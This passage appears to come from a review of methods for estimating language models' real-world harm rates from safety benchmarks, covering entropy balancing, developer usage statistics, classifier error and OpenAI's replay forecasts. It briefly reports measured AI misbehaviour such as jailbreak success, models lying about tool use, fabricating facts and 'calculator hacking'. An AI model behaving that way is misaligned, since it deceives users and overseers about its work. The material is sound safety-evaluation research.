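The simulations show more fairly what the flexible method can do, because its form was correct by design. In scenarios iii and iv, with the product included, coverage for the yes/no outcome stayed between 93.7% and 95.2%. However, the estimates were more variable. In scenario iv with the smallest samples, this offset the method's smaller bias, and both methods had a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 3.2 percentage points. With the largest samples, the error was 1.9 points for the flexible method and 2.5 for entropy balancing. When Sheng and colleagues gave the flexible method a wrong form, its bias and spread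 were comparable to those of entropy balancing, and its intervals also missed the true value too often.

The averages sometimes can't determine an interaction term. In the four-cell example, the evaluator has three equations, one each for the share of dangerous subjects (A), the share of jailbreak wording (B) and the total weight. A density ratio with a constant and separate coefficients for A, B and their product has four unknowns. Assuming that A and B have the same coefficient leaves three unknowns, but both shares fall from 50% to 10%, so their equations become identical and only two distinct equations remain. Every joint share of A and B from 0% to 10% then fits equally well.

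### Treatment effects and single averages

Most other simulations of entropy balancing with target averages estimate treatment effects, where errors shared by the two treatment groups cancel. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* proves that an estimated effect can be consistent even when both of the usual conditions fail. This holds if the effect itself is linear in the features with published averages and treatment assignment follows a logistic model in the balanced features. A randomised trial automatically satisfies the second requirement.

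In one of the paper's simulations, a feature x₄ tends to be higher in the target population, but the analyst doesn't know its average there. Each unit of x₄ lowers the outcome by 0.4 in both arms. Based on the published design, the weighted average in each arm should be about 0.1 too high. This error cancels in the difference between the arms, but it would remain in an estimated harm rate.

An evaluator could get some of this benefit by comparing two models on the same prompts. If an unmeasured style of wording adds one percentage point to both models' harm rates, the difference between them stays the same. For rare harms, though, the wording is more likely to multiply each rate than to add a fixed amount. If it raises one model's rate from 0.1% to 1% and the other's from 1% to 10%, it adds 0.9 points to one and 9 to the other, and most of that error would stay in the comparison.

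With that caution, treatment-effect simulations can test the half of double robustness that Sheng and colleagues left out. Josey and colleagues simulated trials with four features and used balancing to match each arm to the target population separately. In one scenario, the outcome was linear in the features supplied to the analyst but the log density ratio was not. With 1,000 trial patients and 1,000 target patients, balancing had an average error of −0.01 for a true effect of 4.0. Weights from a fitted model of trial participation, which needs individual target records, were off by 0.78. In another scenario, the density ratio had the right form but the outcome did not. Balancing was off by −0.08 for a true effect of 8.9, and linear regression by −1.41. So balancing needed only one of the two forms to be right, as the theory predicts, although its error in the second scenario grew to −0.26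 with only 200 trial patients.

Josey and colleagues also hid a feature that lowers the treatment effect by 1 in patients who have it. The feature is present in 60% of the target population and 40% of the trial. Leaving it out should therefore produce an error of 0.2, and with 1,000 patients in each sample, all six methods they compared had average errors of 0.19 to 0.21. The true effect was −0.1, so a typical estimate had the wrong sign. The doubly robust methods that used individual target records did no better than balancing.

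Two checks use real intensive care records to estimate whether an early heart ultrasound improves 28-day survival. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* repeatedly split 6,361 patients into source and target samples, making older and sicker patients more likely to land in the target. Its method usually had the smallest error of the methods compared, especially when the samples differed a lot. But both samples came from the same pool, and the selection rule gave every kind of patient a chance of entering either. Exchangeability and positivity therefore held by construction, so the study tested only the weighting.

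*Confidence Interval Construction for Causally Generalized Estimates With Target Sample Summary Information* (Chen, Chen and Yu, 2026) reports a harder check. It uses data from 1,364 patients in surgical intensive care to predict the effect of ultrasound on survival among 4,997 patients in medical intensive care, who were slightly older and more severely ill. The estimated survival benefit was 2.9 percentage points in the surgical units. Balancing the surgical patients to match the medical patients' means and variances raised the estimate to 5.3 points, compared with 6.3 from the medical units' own data. Balancing closed about 70% of the gap, which is encouraging, but the confidence interval around 5.3 runs from −0.7 to 10.8 and includes the unadjusted 2.9. The 6.3 is also only an estimate of the true effect, because doctors chose which patients got the ultrasound.

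### Weak overlap in small samples

Josey and colleagues simulated a scenario in which the trial and target populations barely resemble each other. One yes/no feature is present in 80% of the trial population and 20% of the target population, and the average of a continuous feature also differs widely between them. With 200 trial patients and 500 target patients, their method found weights in only 49.0% of runs. Enlarging the target sample to 1,000 did not help, because the trial still had too few patients who resembled the target population. With 1,000 trial patients, the method found weights in every run.

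Matching each arm separately is harder because each arm has only about 100 patients. Matching the whole trial at once is closer to what an evaluator would do with a single set of prompts, and it failed to find weights in only about 7.5% of the small-sample runs. When it did find weights, the results were erratic. With 200 trial patients and 1,000 target patients, its mean squared error was 3.17, compared with 1.18 when overlap was good.

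Matching extra features can also leave the weighting with no solution. Yan and colleagues recommend matching more published moments to reduce bias, which is right when the moments matter to the outcome. Josey and colleagues added four features that have no influence on the outcome, two of which differ between the populations. With 200 trial patients and 500 target patients, the share of runs with a solution fell from 100% to 64.2%. An evaluator with a few hundred prompts should therefore be selective about which usage averages to match, giving priority to the features most closely tied to harm.

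### Noise in the usage averages

Usage averages come from a sample of logged prompts, so they contain sampling error. Sheng and colleagues derive a variance for the entropy balancing estimate that keeps this error separate from the noise in the evaluation. With n evaluation items and m logged prompts,

variance ≈ var(U)/n + ωᵀΣ*ω/m,

U = π(X){Y − μ − ω·(Φ(X) − φ*)}.

Here π(X) is the limiting weight, μ is the value the estimate converges to, and Σ* is the covariance matrix of the features in traffic. The vector ω holds the slopes from a weighted linear regression of harm on the matched features. The first term is noise from the evaluation, which comes from variation in harm that this regression doesn't explain. The second term is noise in the averages, multiplied by how strongly the estimate depends on them.

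In the four-cell example, both slopes are 0.02, so a published share of A that is one percentage point too high raises the estimated harm rate by about 0.02 points. The first term gives a standard error of 0.05 points. (This is slightly more than the earlier figure of 0.04 because the formula lets the number of items in each cell vary by chance.) If 1% of traffic has both features, the second term gives a standard error of

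√(2 × 0.02² × 0.09 / m),

which is 0.027 points for a thousand logged prompts and 0.0008 for a million. Prompts from the same user tend to resemble each other, so a million prompts carry less information than a million independent ones. But even if they were worth only 10,000, the standard error from this source would be 0.008 points, which is still small beside the noise from the evaluation.

Medical target samples are much smaller, so ignoring the second term can be a serious mistake. Josey and colleagues built 95% intervals that treated the target averages as exact. With 500 target patients, coverage was 62.3% for a trial of 1,000 and 28.9% for a trial of 10,000. The larger trial did worse because the intervals narrowed while the error in the averages stayed the same. With 10,000 target patients and a trial of 1,000, coverage was 90.2%. An evaluation of a few thousand prompts matched to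 millions of logged ones would have a far more favourable ratio of target to evaluation data.

It is better to match the published averages and widen the interval afterwards to allow for noise than to let these targets move within their margins of error while solving for the weights. Sheng and colleagues show that letting the targets move can make the estimate inconsistent even when harm and the log density ratio are both linear. The optimiser shifts the targets towards the evaluation set's own averages because this makes the weights more equal, and the shift does not shrink away when both samples grow in proportion.

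Chen and colleagues do this by simulation. They redraw the source cases with replacement, shift the target averages by random amounts that reflect their sampling error, and compute new weights and a new estimate. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates forms the interval. The analyst needs the correlations between the averages and the variance of each one, which for a share follows from the share itself. If the correlations are unpublished, Chen and colleagues borrow them from the source data. Sheng and colleagues object that the borrowed correlations may be wrong when the populations differ. They would surely be wrong for a curated evaluation set. Sheng and colleagues' formula instead estimates Σ* from the weighted source cases, which is reliable only if the log density ratio is linear. With millions of logged prompts, neither problem matters much, because sampling error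 in the target averages adds very little uncertainty to the estimate.

In simulations with about 400 source and 400 target cases, the resampled intervals covered the true effect about 95% of the time when the conditions for consistency held. In one scenario, where the effect depended on an unmatched feature that differed between the populations, the average estimate was −0.24, the true effect was −0.04, and coverage fell to 76%. Like the formula, resampling doesn't reveal this kind of error. It also can't account for failures the evaluation never found, because if no ordinary prompt in the set led to harm, none will in any redrawn set.

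With half as many cases and more widely spread features, 26% of the redrawn datasets in one scenario had no exact weights, and coverage fell to 87.3%. Allowing approximate balance in those datasets raised coverage to 92.6%, but the average interval widened from about 1.5 units to 2.6. In a scenario where the estimate was badly biased, the same change raised coverage from 60.9% to 90.2% by widening the intervals. The estimate itself did not improve, and its average was still near zero when the true effect was 0.8.

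A developer may add random noise to the published averages so that no one can infer a particular user's prompts from them, and this noise does not necessarily shrink as the logs grow. Suppose the noise in each average has a standard deviation of one percentage point. In the four-cell example, noise in the separate shares of A and B adds only about 0.03 points of standard error to the estimated harm rate. If the evaluator also matches the share of prompts with both A and B, one point of noise in that share becomes 0.2 points in the harm rate, because 20% of such prompts lead to harm. Combined with the 0.32 points of standard error from the evaluation, this widens the 95% interval around 1.6% from 1.0–2.2% to 0.9–2.3%.

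Noise of this size is worse for rare features. A true share of 0.5% would come out negative in 31% of releases, and no weights can match a negative share. The developer can reduce the problem by adding less noise to the few averages that matter most to harm. It can also publish how much noise it added, so that the evaluator can include it in the second term of the variance.

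## Comparisons of safety benchmarks with real traffic

Hospitals and cancer registries record age and tumour size in much the same way, so medical researchers can usually describe their study and target populations in the same terms. Evaluators of language models can't assume the same of benchmarks and traffic. The accuracy of a reweighted estimate depends on how much benchmarks differ from real traffic and on whether the averages that developers publish have much to do with harm.

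### Distance from ordinary chat

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Kaur turned each prompt into a list of numbers in two ways. TF-IDF counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to those that are rare in the whole collection of texts. A sentence embedding comes from a neural network trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The usual similarity score for two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

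Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by embeddings. Their average similarity to the chat queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The similarity among benchmark prompts also makes estimates less precise, because similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together. By Kaur's formula, if AdvBench's 520 prompts were in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same group, they would give about the same precision as 274 independent prompts.

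Kaur also measured the distance between whole collections in two ways. Sliced Wasserstein distance is how far the points of one collection would have to move to match the other, averaged over many one-dimensional projections of the data. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the similarity within each collection with the similarity between them. On these measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the chat queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together are not enough to show what deployment looks like. But the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chat queries, so these distances are weak evidence that benchmarks are unusually far from chat.

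A large average distance in embedding space doesn't prove that positivity fails. Reweighting needs overlap, and the average distance can be large even when the two sets overlap. If 1% of chat queries were exactly the kind of prompt found in the benchmarks, the average similarity between benchmarks and chat would rise by only about 0.001, too little to notice. The four-cell evaluation set is also far from its traffic, yet it covers every cell. Positivity does fail for AdvBench and HarmBench on their own, but the evidence for this is their design. They consist of harmful requests, so they exclude ordinary ones, such as a request for a soup recipe.

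The distances bear more on exchangeability. A benchmark prompt and a user's prompt can match on topic and length and still be far apart in embedding space. When they are, an evaluator who measures only topic and length misses much of what distinguishes them. Some of those differences may be irrelevant to harm, and embeddings alone can't establish which ones matter.

Kaur notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use and that real traffic also contains deliberate attacks. An adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary chat and still resemble real attacks closely, as its designers intend. The lack of attacks in the comparison is a serious gap because they may account for most of the harm. If attacks make up 1% of traffic and succeed 10% of the time, while one in 10,000 ordinary prompts leads to harm, attacks cause about 91% of harmful outputs. Kaur knows of no large public collection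 of real attack traffic and argues that building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### What a clean benchmark implies about deployment

Even a perfect benchmark score puts no limit on the harm rate in real traffic unless some assumption links the benchmark's prompts to that traffic. Kaur proves this by supposing that a model does harm only on prompts in some region A, which is very rare in the benchmark and very common in deployment. The model will probably get a perfect score even though it harms nearly everyone who uses it. For example, if A makes up 0.1% of the distribution that the benchmark's prompts are drawn from, a benchmark of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of containing none from A. If A also makes up 90% of traffic, the harm rate in deployment could be 90%.

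One assumption that would link them is a limit on the density ratio. If exchangeability and positivity hold and no kind of prompt is more than W times as common in traffic as in the benchmark, then

μ* = E[w(X)Y] ≤ W × E[Y].

Kaur calculates that zero harms in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the benchmark's harm rate. If W were 10, the limit for traffic would be 5.7%. But W can't be calculated from usage averages, because they don't show the shares of most combinations of features. AdvBench has no finite W, because ordinary prompts are common in traffic but absent from the benchmark.

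Entropy balancing makes a different linking assumption, that either harm or the log density ratio is linear in the published features, so its usefulness depends heavily on which features developers publish.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

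OpenAI's data dictionary for version 1.0 of these statistics describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from accounts with a declared age of at least 18. A language model gives each message one of 24 labels, such as translation or computer programming. The published tables merge these into seven topics: writing, practical guidance, technical help, seeking information, self-expression, multimedia, and other or unknown. They also show whether a message is work-related and whether the user is asking for information, asking for a task to be done, or just expressing something.

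Some joint shares can be calculated because OpenAI publishes topic shares separately for work and non-work messages, along with the overall share of messages that are for work. If a quarter of messages were for work and 40% of those were writing, work-related writing would be 10% of all messages. An evaluator could add this product to the list of matched features. The same multiplication gives the joint share of work and asking, but the dictionary lists no table that crosses topic with asking, and none that crosses all three. There are also tables by age and topic, but only for users who reported their age.

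Small categories mostly disappear from OpenAI's usage statistics. OpenAI rounds shares to three decimal places, so a category with 5 messages in 10,000 would appear as either 0% or 0.1%. It also groups rare work activities together, omits countries with too little data, and adds random noise to protect privacy. Even before the noise, a category of that size would have only about 50 messages in a month's sample, giving its share a relative standard error of about 14%.

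Other features come in forms an evaluator can't use directly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports only languages with at least a million active users. It assigns each user the language used in the largest share of their messages, and shows each language's share of users relative to July 2023. To match the share of prompts in Spanish, an evaluator would need Spanish's share of messages at a stated date.

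### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations into more than 30 types by what Claude produces. Explanations make up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. The report also breaks these types down by purpose (work, personal or coursework), so it too contains joint information. Documents and reports are the main output of 20% of work conversations and 6% of personal ones. The accompanying data combine ordinary chat with Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks, and give separate monthly figures for API traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic.

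The usage shares are shares of conversations, whereas μ* is a rate per prompt. If half of all conversations have one prompt and half have nine, the long ones make up 50% of conversations but 90% of prompts. Matching shares of conversations would then give far too little weight to the uses that are common in long conversations.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot comes closer to what an evaluator needs. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The researchers saw only categories and their sizes. According to the report's appendix, questions can have multiple-choice or numeric answers, and a program can compute simple quantities such as the number of user messages. In principle, an evaluator could ask for the share of conversations with jailbreak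 wording and the share that also concern a dangerous subject.

The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic also drops any category, or intersection of categories, below a minimum size. It plans to raise these minimums substantially, but the appendix doesn't give the numbers. The software developer Simon Willison mentions a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster in his notes on a video about an earlier version of the tool. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, that minimum would hide any category below 0.4%, including many that safety evaluators care about most.

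Anthropic also withheld the categories that described how users got around its safeguards, though it shared most categories that described misuse. In each study it redacted or removed 2% to 3% of the open-ended clusters, covering 3% to 4% of conversations. Anthropic might agree to release a count of prompts with jailbreak wording, since a count reveals much less than a description of the wording.

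### Whether the published features predict harm

The published topics probably predict harm poorly. None of OpenAI's 24 labels concerns harm. Questions about changing a tyre and making a nerve agent could both count as how-to advice, and the difference between them affects the harm rate far more than the difference between advice and translation.

Matching a feature like this can leave a large error uncorrected. Suppose 60% of the prompts on every topic in an evaluation set are harmful requests, compared with 1% in traffic, and the model fails on 10% of harmful requests and on nothing else. The unweighted harm rate is 6%. Because the rate is the same for every topic, the estimate stays at 6% even if the evaluator matches all seven topic shares exactly, whatever those shares are. The true rate is 0.1%.

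Hazard categories are a better basis for reweighting. In figures that Yu and colleagues compiled, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, failed to refuse 19% of self-harm requests and 51% of requests about violence or extremism. But they also cite work showing that prompts under one label, such as violent wrongdoing, include groups as different as operational planning and role-play, and they add that some harmless-looking prompts elicit harmful responses. So even if a developer published each hazard's share of traffic, it would be doubtful that benchmark prompts and real prompts in the same category were exchangeable.

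The topic shares could still be useful alongside better features. Coding requests and medical questions may carry different risks, so once the evaluator has matched the share of harmful requests, reweighting by topic could correct some of the remaining error. On their own, the published shares are mainly useful for finding gaps in coverage. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. An evaluation set with only text prompts misses much of this traffic.

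The mix of topics also changes quickly. During the period covered by OpenAI's 2025 usage study, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of messages and writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary. The mix can change a lot even within a week. In Anthropic's June report, personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

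Public conversations are an imperfect substitute for the developer's own figures. In *How people use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed 202,590 complete conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using the same 24 categories as OpenAI. Their sample contained more writing and information-seeking, and less technical help, than OpenAI's global averages. Most of this gap may reflect real differences between users, but the researchers and OpenAI labelled their data separately, and differences in labelling can produce a gap even between identical populations.

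### When different classifiers label the prompts

Entropy balancing assumes that a prompt's features don't depend on who labels them. In practice, the developer's classifier labels the logs, while the evaluator's classifier or a person labels the evaluation items. If the two disagree about what counts as jailbreak wording, the weighting matches the share of jailbreak prompts under the evaluator's labels to a target share computed from the developer's.

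For a yes/no feature with true share s in traffic, the developer reports

s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × false-positive rate,

where sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of other prompts that it flags by mistake. For rare features, the false positives can outnumber the true cases. In the first section's invented example (jailbreak wording in 60% of the evaluation set and 1% of traffic, with harm rates of 10% with it and 0.2% without), the true harm rate is 0.30%. If the developer's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, it reports a share of 2.88%, almost three times the truth.

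Running the developer's classifier on the evaluation items ensures that a label means the same thing in the evaluation and the usage statistics, but in this example it makes the estimate much worse. OpenAI has published the full prompts for its topic classifier, so an evaluator could try this method, though the same prompt may produce different labels in a different model.

| Labels on evaluation items | Labels in the logs | Estimated harm rate |
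|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.30% |
| Correct | Classifier | 0.48% |
| Classifier | Correct | 1.58% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 1.74% |

The classifier misses a tenth of jailbreaks in both traffic and the evaluation set. The missed jailbreaks are only 0.1% of unflagged prompts in traffic, where jailbreaks are rare, but 13% of unflagged items in the evaluation set. The weighting gives the unflagged evaluation items 97% of the total weight to represent ordinary users. Evaluation items and traffic prompts are therefore not exchangeable when they share only a classifier label, though they are when they share the same true wording.

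It is better to label the evaluation items as accurately as possible, by hand if necessary, and to correct the developer's figure:

s = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here the corrected share is (2.88% − 2%)/(90% − 2%), or 1%, which matches the true share. But the correction is sensitive to the error rates. If the evaluator believed the false-positive rate was 2.5%, the corrected share would be 0.43%, less than half the true share. The developer would have to measure these error rates on its own traffic and publish them.

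Error rates measured on one dataset may not hold on another. In Anthropic's pilot, researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's bias towards casual and creative use. Anthropic also removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

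Published accuracy figures for these tools give limited assurance that they can measure harm rates. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool, reports that it reconstructed the distribution of topics in a synthetic dataset with 94% accuracy. That is good for broad topics, but the estimate for a feature with a 1% share could be badly wrong without much affecting the overall figure. In the appendix, Anthropic says that the validation covered only topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour, and that the tool tends to overstate safety problems. It advises researchers to measure how common a harm is with fixed categories, which entropy balancing also needs, rather than with the tool's open-ended clusters.

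### Failure rates weighted by prevalence

The prevalence weighting by Yu and colleagues avoids developers' statistics altogether. The first section gave two of their results for Claude 3 Haiku on the benchmark AIR 2024, and their appendix covers 19 other models too. These are all four results for Haiku, with a total added:

| Category | Failure to refuse | Share of WildChat queries | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
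| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1.15% |
| Violence or extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Total | | 6.91% | 1.28% |

(A table in the paper's main text swaps the results for the last two categories, giving violence a frequency greater than its whole share of queries. The appendix has them the right way round.)

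The total is equivalent to post-stratification on a single feature if no query belongs to two categories and the other 93% of queries never lead to harm. Entropy balancing would have exposed the second assumption. Every benchmark item belongs to some category of harm, so no weights could reduce those categories to 7% of the total weight, and the method would have failed until someone added ordinary prompts.

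Sexual content supplies 90% of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the benchmark's sexual prompts are exchangeable with WildChat's. A WildChat request for romantic fiction may have little in common with a benchmark prompt written to test a prohibition. If the model's true harm rate on WildChat's sexual prompts were a fifth of the benchmark figure, the total would fall from 1.28% to 0.36%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and say they aim to show how much prevalence matters rather than to estimate risk precisely.

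They are persuasive on that narrower point. They also say that the reweighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same share, but not for totals. Claude 3 Opus refused slightly more of the whole benchmark than Claude 3 Haiku did (84.4% against 82.7%), but it refused fewer sexual requests. After weighting, its total failure rate is higher than Haiku's (2.0% against 1.3%), which reverses their ranking.

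The failure rate also has to use the same unit as the prevalence. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts had one, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the failure rate they face is uncertain by a factor of five even before any weighting.

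### The copyright example

Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright failures might cost a company. HarmBench inserts copyright requests into a fixed set of jailbreak templates, and GPT-4 Turbo, another older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of them. About 1% of WildChat queries (9,845 of 1,039,785) contain well-known jailbreak patterns. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.006%, or about 6 failures per 100,000 queries.

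This multiplication assumes that users' jailbreaks work as often as HarmBench's templates, which is exchangeability within one cell. It also treats every jailbreak in WildChat as an attempt to obtain copyrighted text. Yu and colleagues had the share of jailbreaks but not the joint share of jailbreaks and copyright requests, which the four-cell example shows is needed. If 5% of the jailbreaks were attempts to obtain copyrighted text, the estimate would drop to 0.0003%.

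Yu and colleagues point out that the calculation omits users who ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak. Full post-stratification would include a cell for these users, which could easily contribute the most to the total. If 0.5% of queries were direct requests and the model complied with 2% of those, they would add 0.01 percentage points, more than the entire jailbreak estimate.

The remaining steps convert the harm rate into a yearly cost. A platform with 1,000 daily users might handle 3.65 million queries a year, which implies about 200 failures. Yu and colleagues assume that 0.2% of failures lead to a lawsuit or payment, which is the ratio of new US copyright cases to takedown notices. But people send takedown notices after somebody has noticed the copying, which is much less likely for text in a private chat. Yu and colleagues then multiply by a typical award of $31,591 to get roughly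 $10,000 a year. That award is the average on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost should be calculated from the ordinary average, which is about 13 times higher if awards follow a log-normal distribution with the reported spread. They present the final figure as an illustration of the method, and it is best read that way.

Their example with current models concerns teenagers' mental health. They had no data on how often teenagers raise each problem with a chatbot, so they used a survey of how common the problems are among US teenagers. This assumes that a teenager who has attempted suicide is as likely to tell a chatbot about it as a teenager with a milder problem is to mention theirs. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times larger for gpt-5.6-sol because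 the calculation assigns 59% of teenage users to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. Per interaction, the estimated burden was higher for claude-sonnet-5, at about 0.5 compared with 0.34.

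## Forecasts checked against production harm rates

Yu and colleagues had no harm rates measured in deployment, so they could not check their weighted estimates. OpenAI can measure these rates for its own models, and in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers compare forecasts made from old traffic with the rates they found after release. This is the closest available test of a pre-release harm-rate estimate. The study didn't use reweighting, so it can't show whether entropy balancing works, but it shows how much a measured rate can change when the prompts or test environment change.

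### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, starts from real conversations with a model already in use. The researchers choose user messages uniformly at random and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix). The new model writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades that reply using a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of replies it flags. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real traffic.

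The prefixes come from traffic similar to future traffic, so every density ratio should be fairly close to 1, and a plain average can serve as the estimate. The method covers only one reply, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the others concern deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The rates for the 11 content categories add up to 0.31% of GPT-5.4's replies, and the combined rate is lower if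 some replies belong to more than one category.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation comes from stable differences between categories, since the graders flagged sexual content 10 to 30 times as often as self-harm in all four models. The typical error is more informative than the correlation, and OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15.

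### The frozen forecasts for GPT-5.4

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

They also registered three hypotheses:

- Replay forecasts more accurately than the previous model's rates, carried forward unchanged.
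- Replay forecasts more accurately than Challenging Prompts, a curated set that OpenAI uses in launch decisions.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies.

To compare forecasts, the researchers scored each one by how probable it made the observed count. If a forecast rate is p and the graders flag K of N replies, the score is

−{K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)} / N,

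and lower is better. They averaged the difference in scores over categories, then asked how often an average at least as favourable to replay would arise if each category's difference were equally likely to have either sign.

| Forecasts | Replay against previous rates | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
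| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes that had favoured replay. A coding error had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. The final comparison with Challenging Prompts is still statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers had already seen the outcomes and say the result should not be called confirmatory. Their audit of production traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis.

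Replay was no more accurate overall than using the previous model's rates as the forecast. The published figures for the 20 categories give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods. Replay was close on the largest change, forecasting that lying about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000, when it rose to 207. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, when they rose to 322. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, so these two results almost exactly cancelled. A large error on calculator hacking then made replay's overall score slightly worse than that of the previous model's rates.

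Replay forecast better than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows in advance which categories will change. If a developer publishes the harm rate it measured for its last model, that rate is already a strong forecast for the next one, and a reweighted evaluation would have to be more accurate to be worth running.

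### Forecasts from curated prompts

The Challenging Prompts are real conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for a newer version. To get a forecast from the scores anyway, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

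log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the curated prompts and q is its rate in production. They fitted α and β to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's score. The table gives the results for the nine categories that the set covers. All columns after the first two are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.4 failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from fitted line | Previous model's rate | Replay forecast | Actual rate |
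|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
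| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The failure rate on curated prompts is about 60 times the production rate for sexual content, 330 times for harassment and 1,200 times for graphic violence, so dividing every curated rate by the same number would not give the production rates. Much of the gap arises because few real conversations touch on any one of these subjects. The rest arises because the curated prompts were chosen from ones on which models had already failed.

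The fitted line has an advantage over entropy balancing because it uses harm rates from past deployments. If curated prompts always produced harm 300 times as often as real traffic, β would correct for the difference. If improvements on the curated set carried over only partly to real use, α would correct for that. Entropy balancing has no such correction, so any consistent difference in harm between comparable curated and real prompts biases the estimate. An outside evaluator could make a similar correction only if the developer published past harm rates.

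Even with that advantage, the line had a larger median error over the nine categories (a factor of 1.9) than replay (1.5) or reusing the previous model's rates (1.4). Its two largest errors were in the categories where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the curated set. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 failed on none, so the line predicted that the production rate would fall almost to zero, but it hardly changed. Entropy balancing applied to the same items would have estimated zero for both categories.

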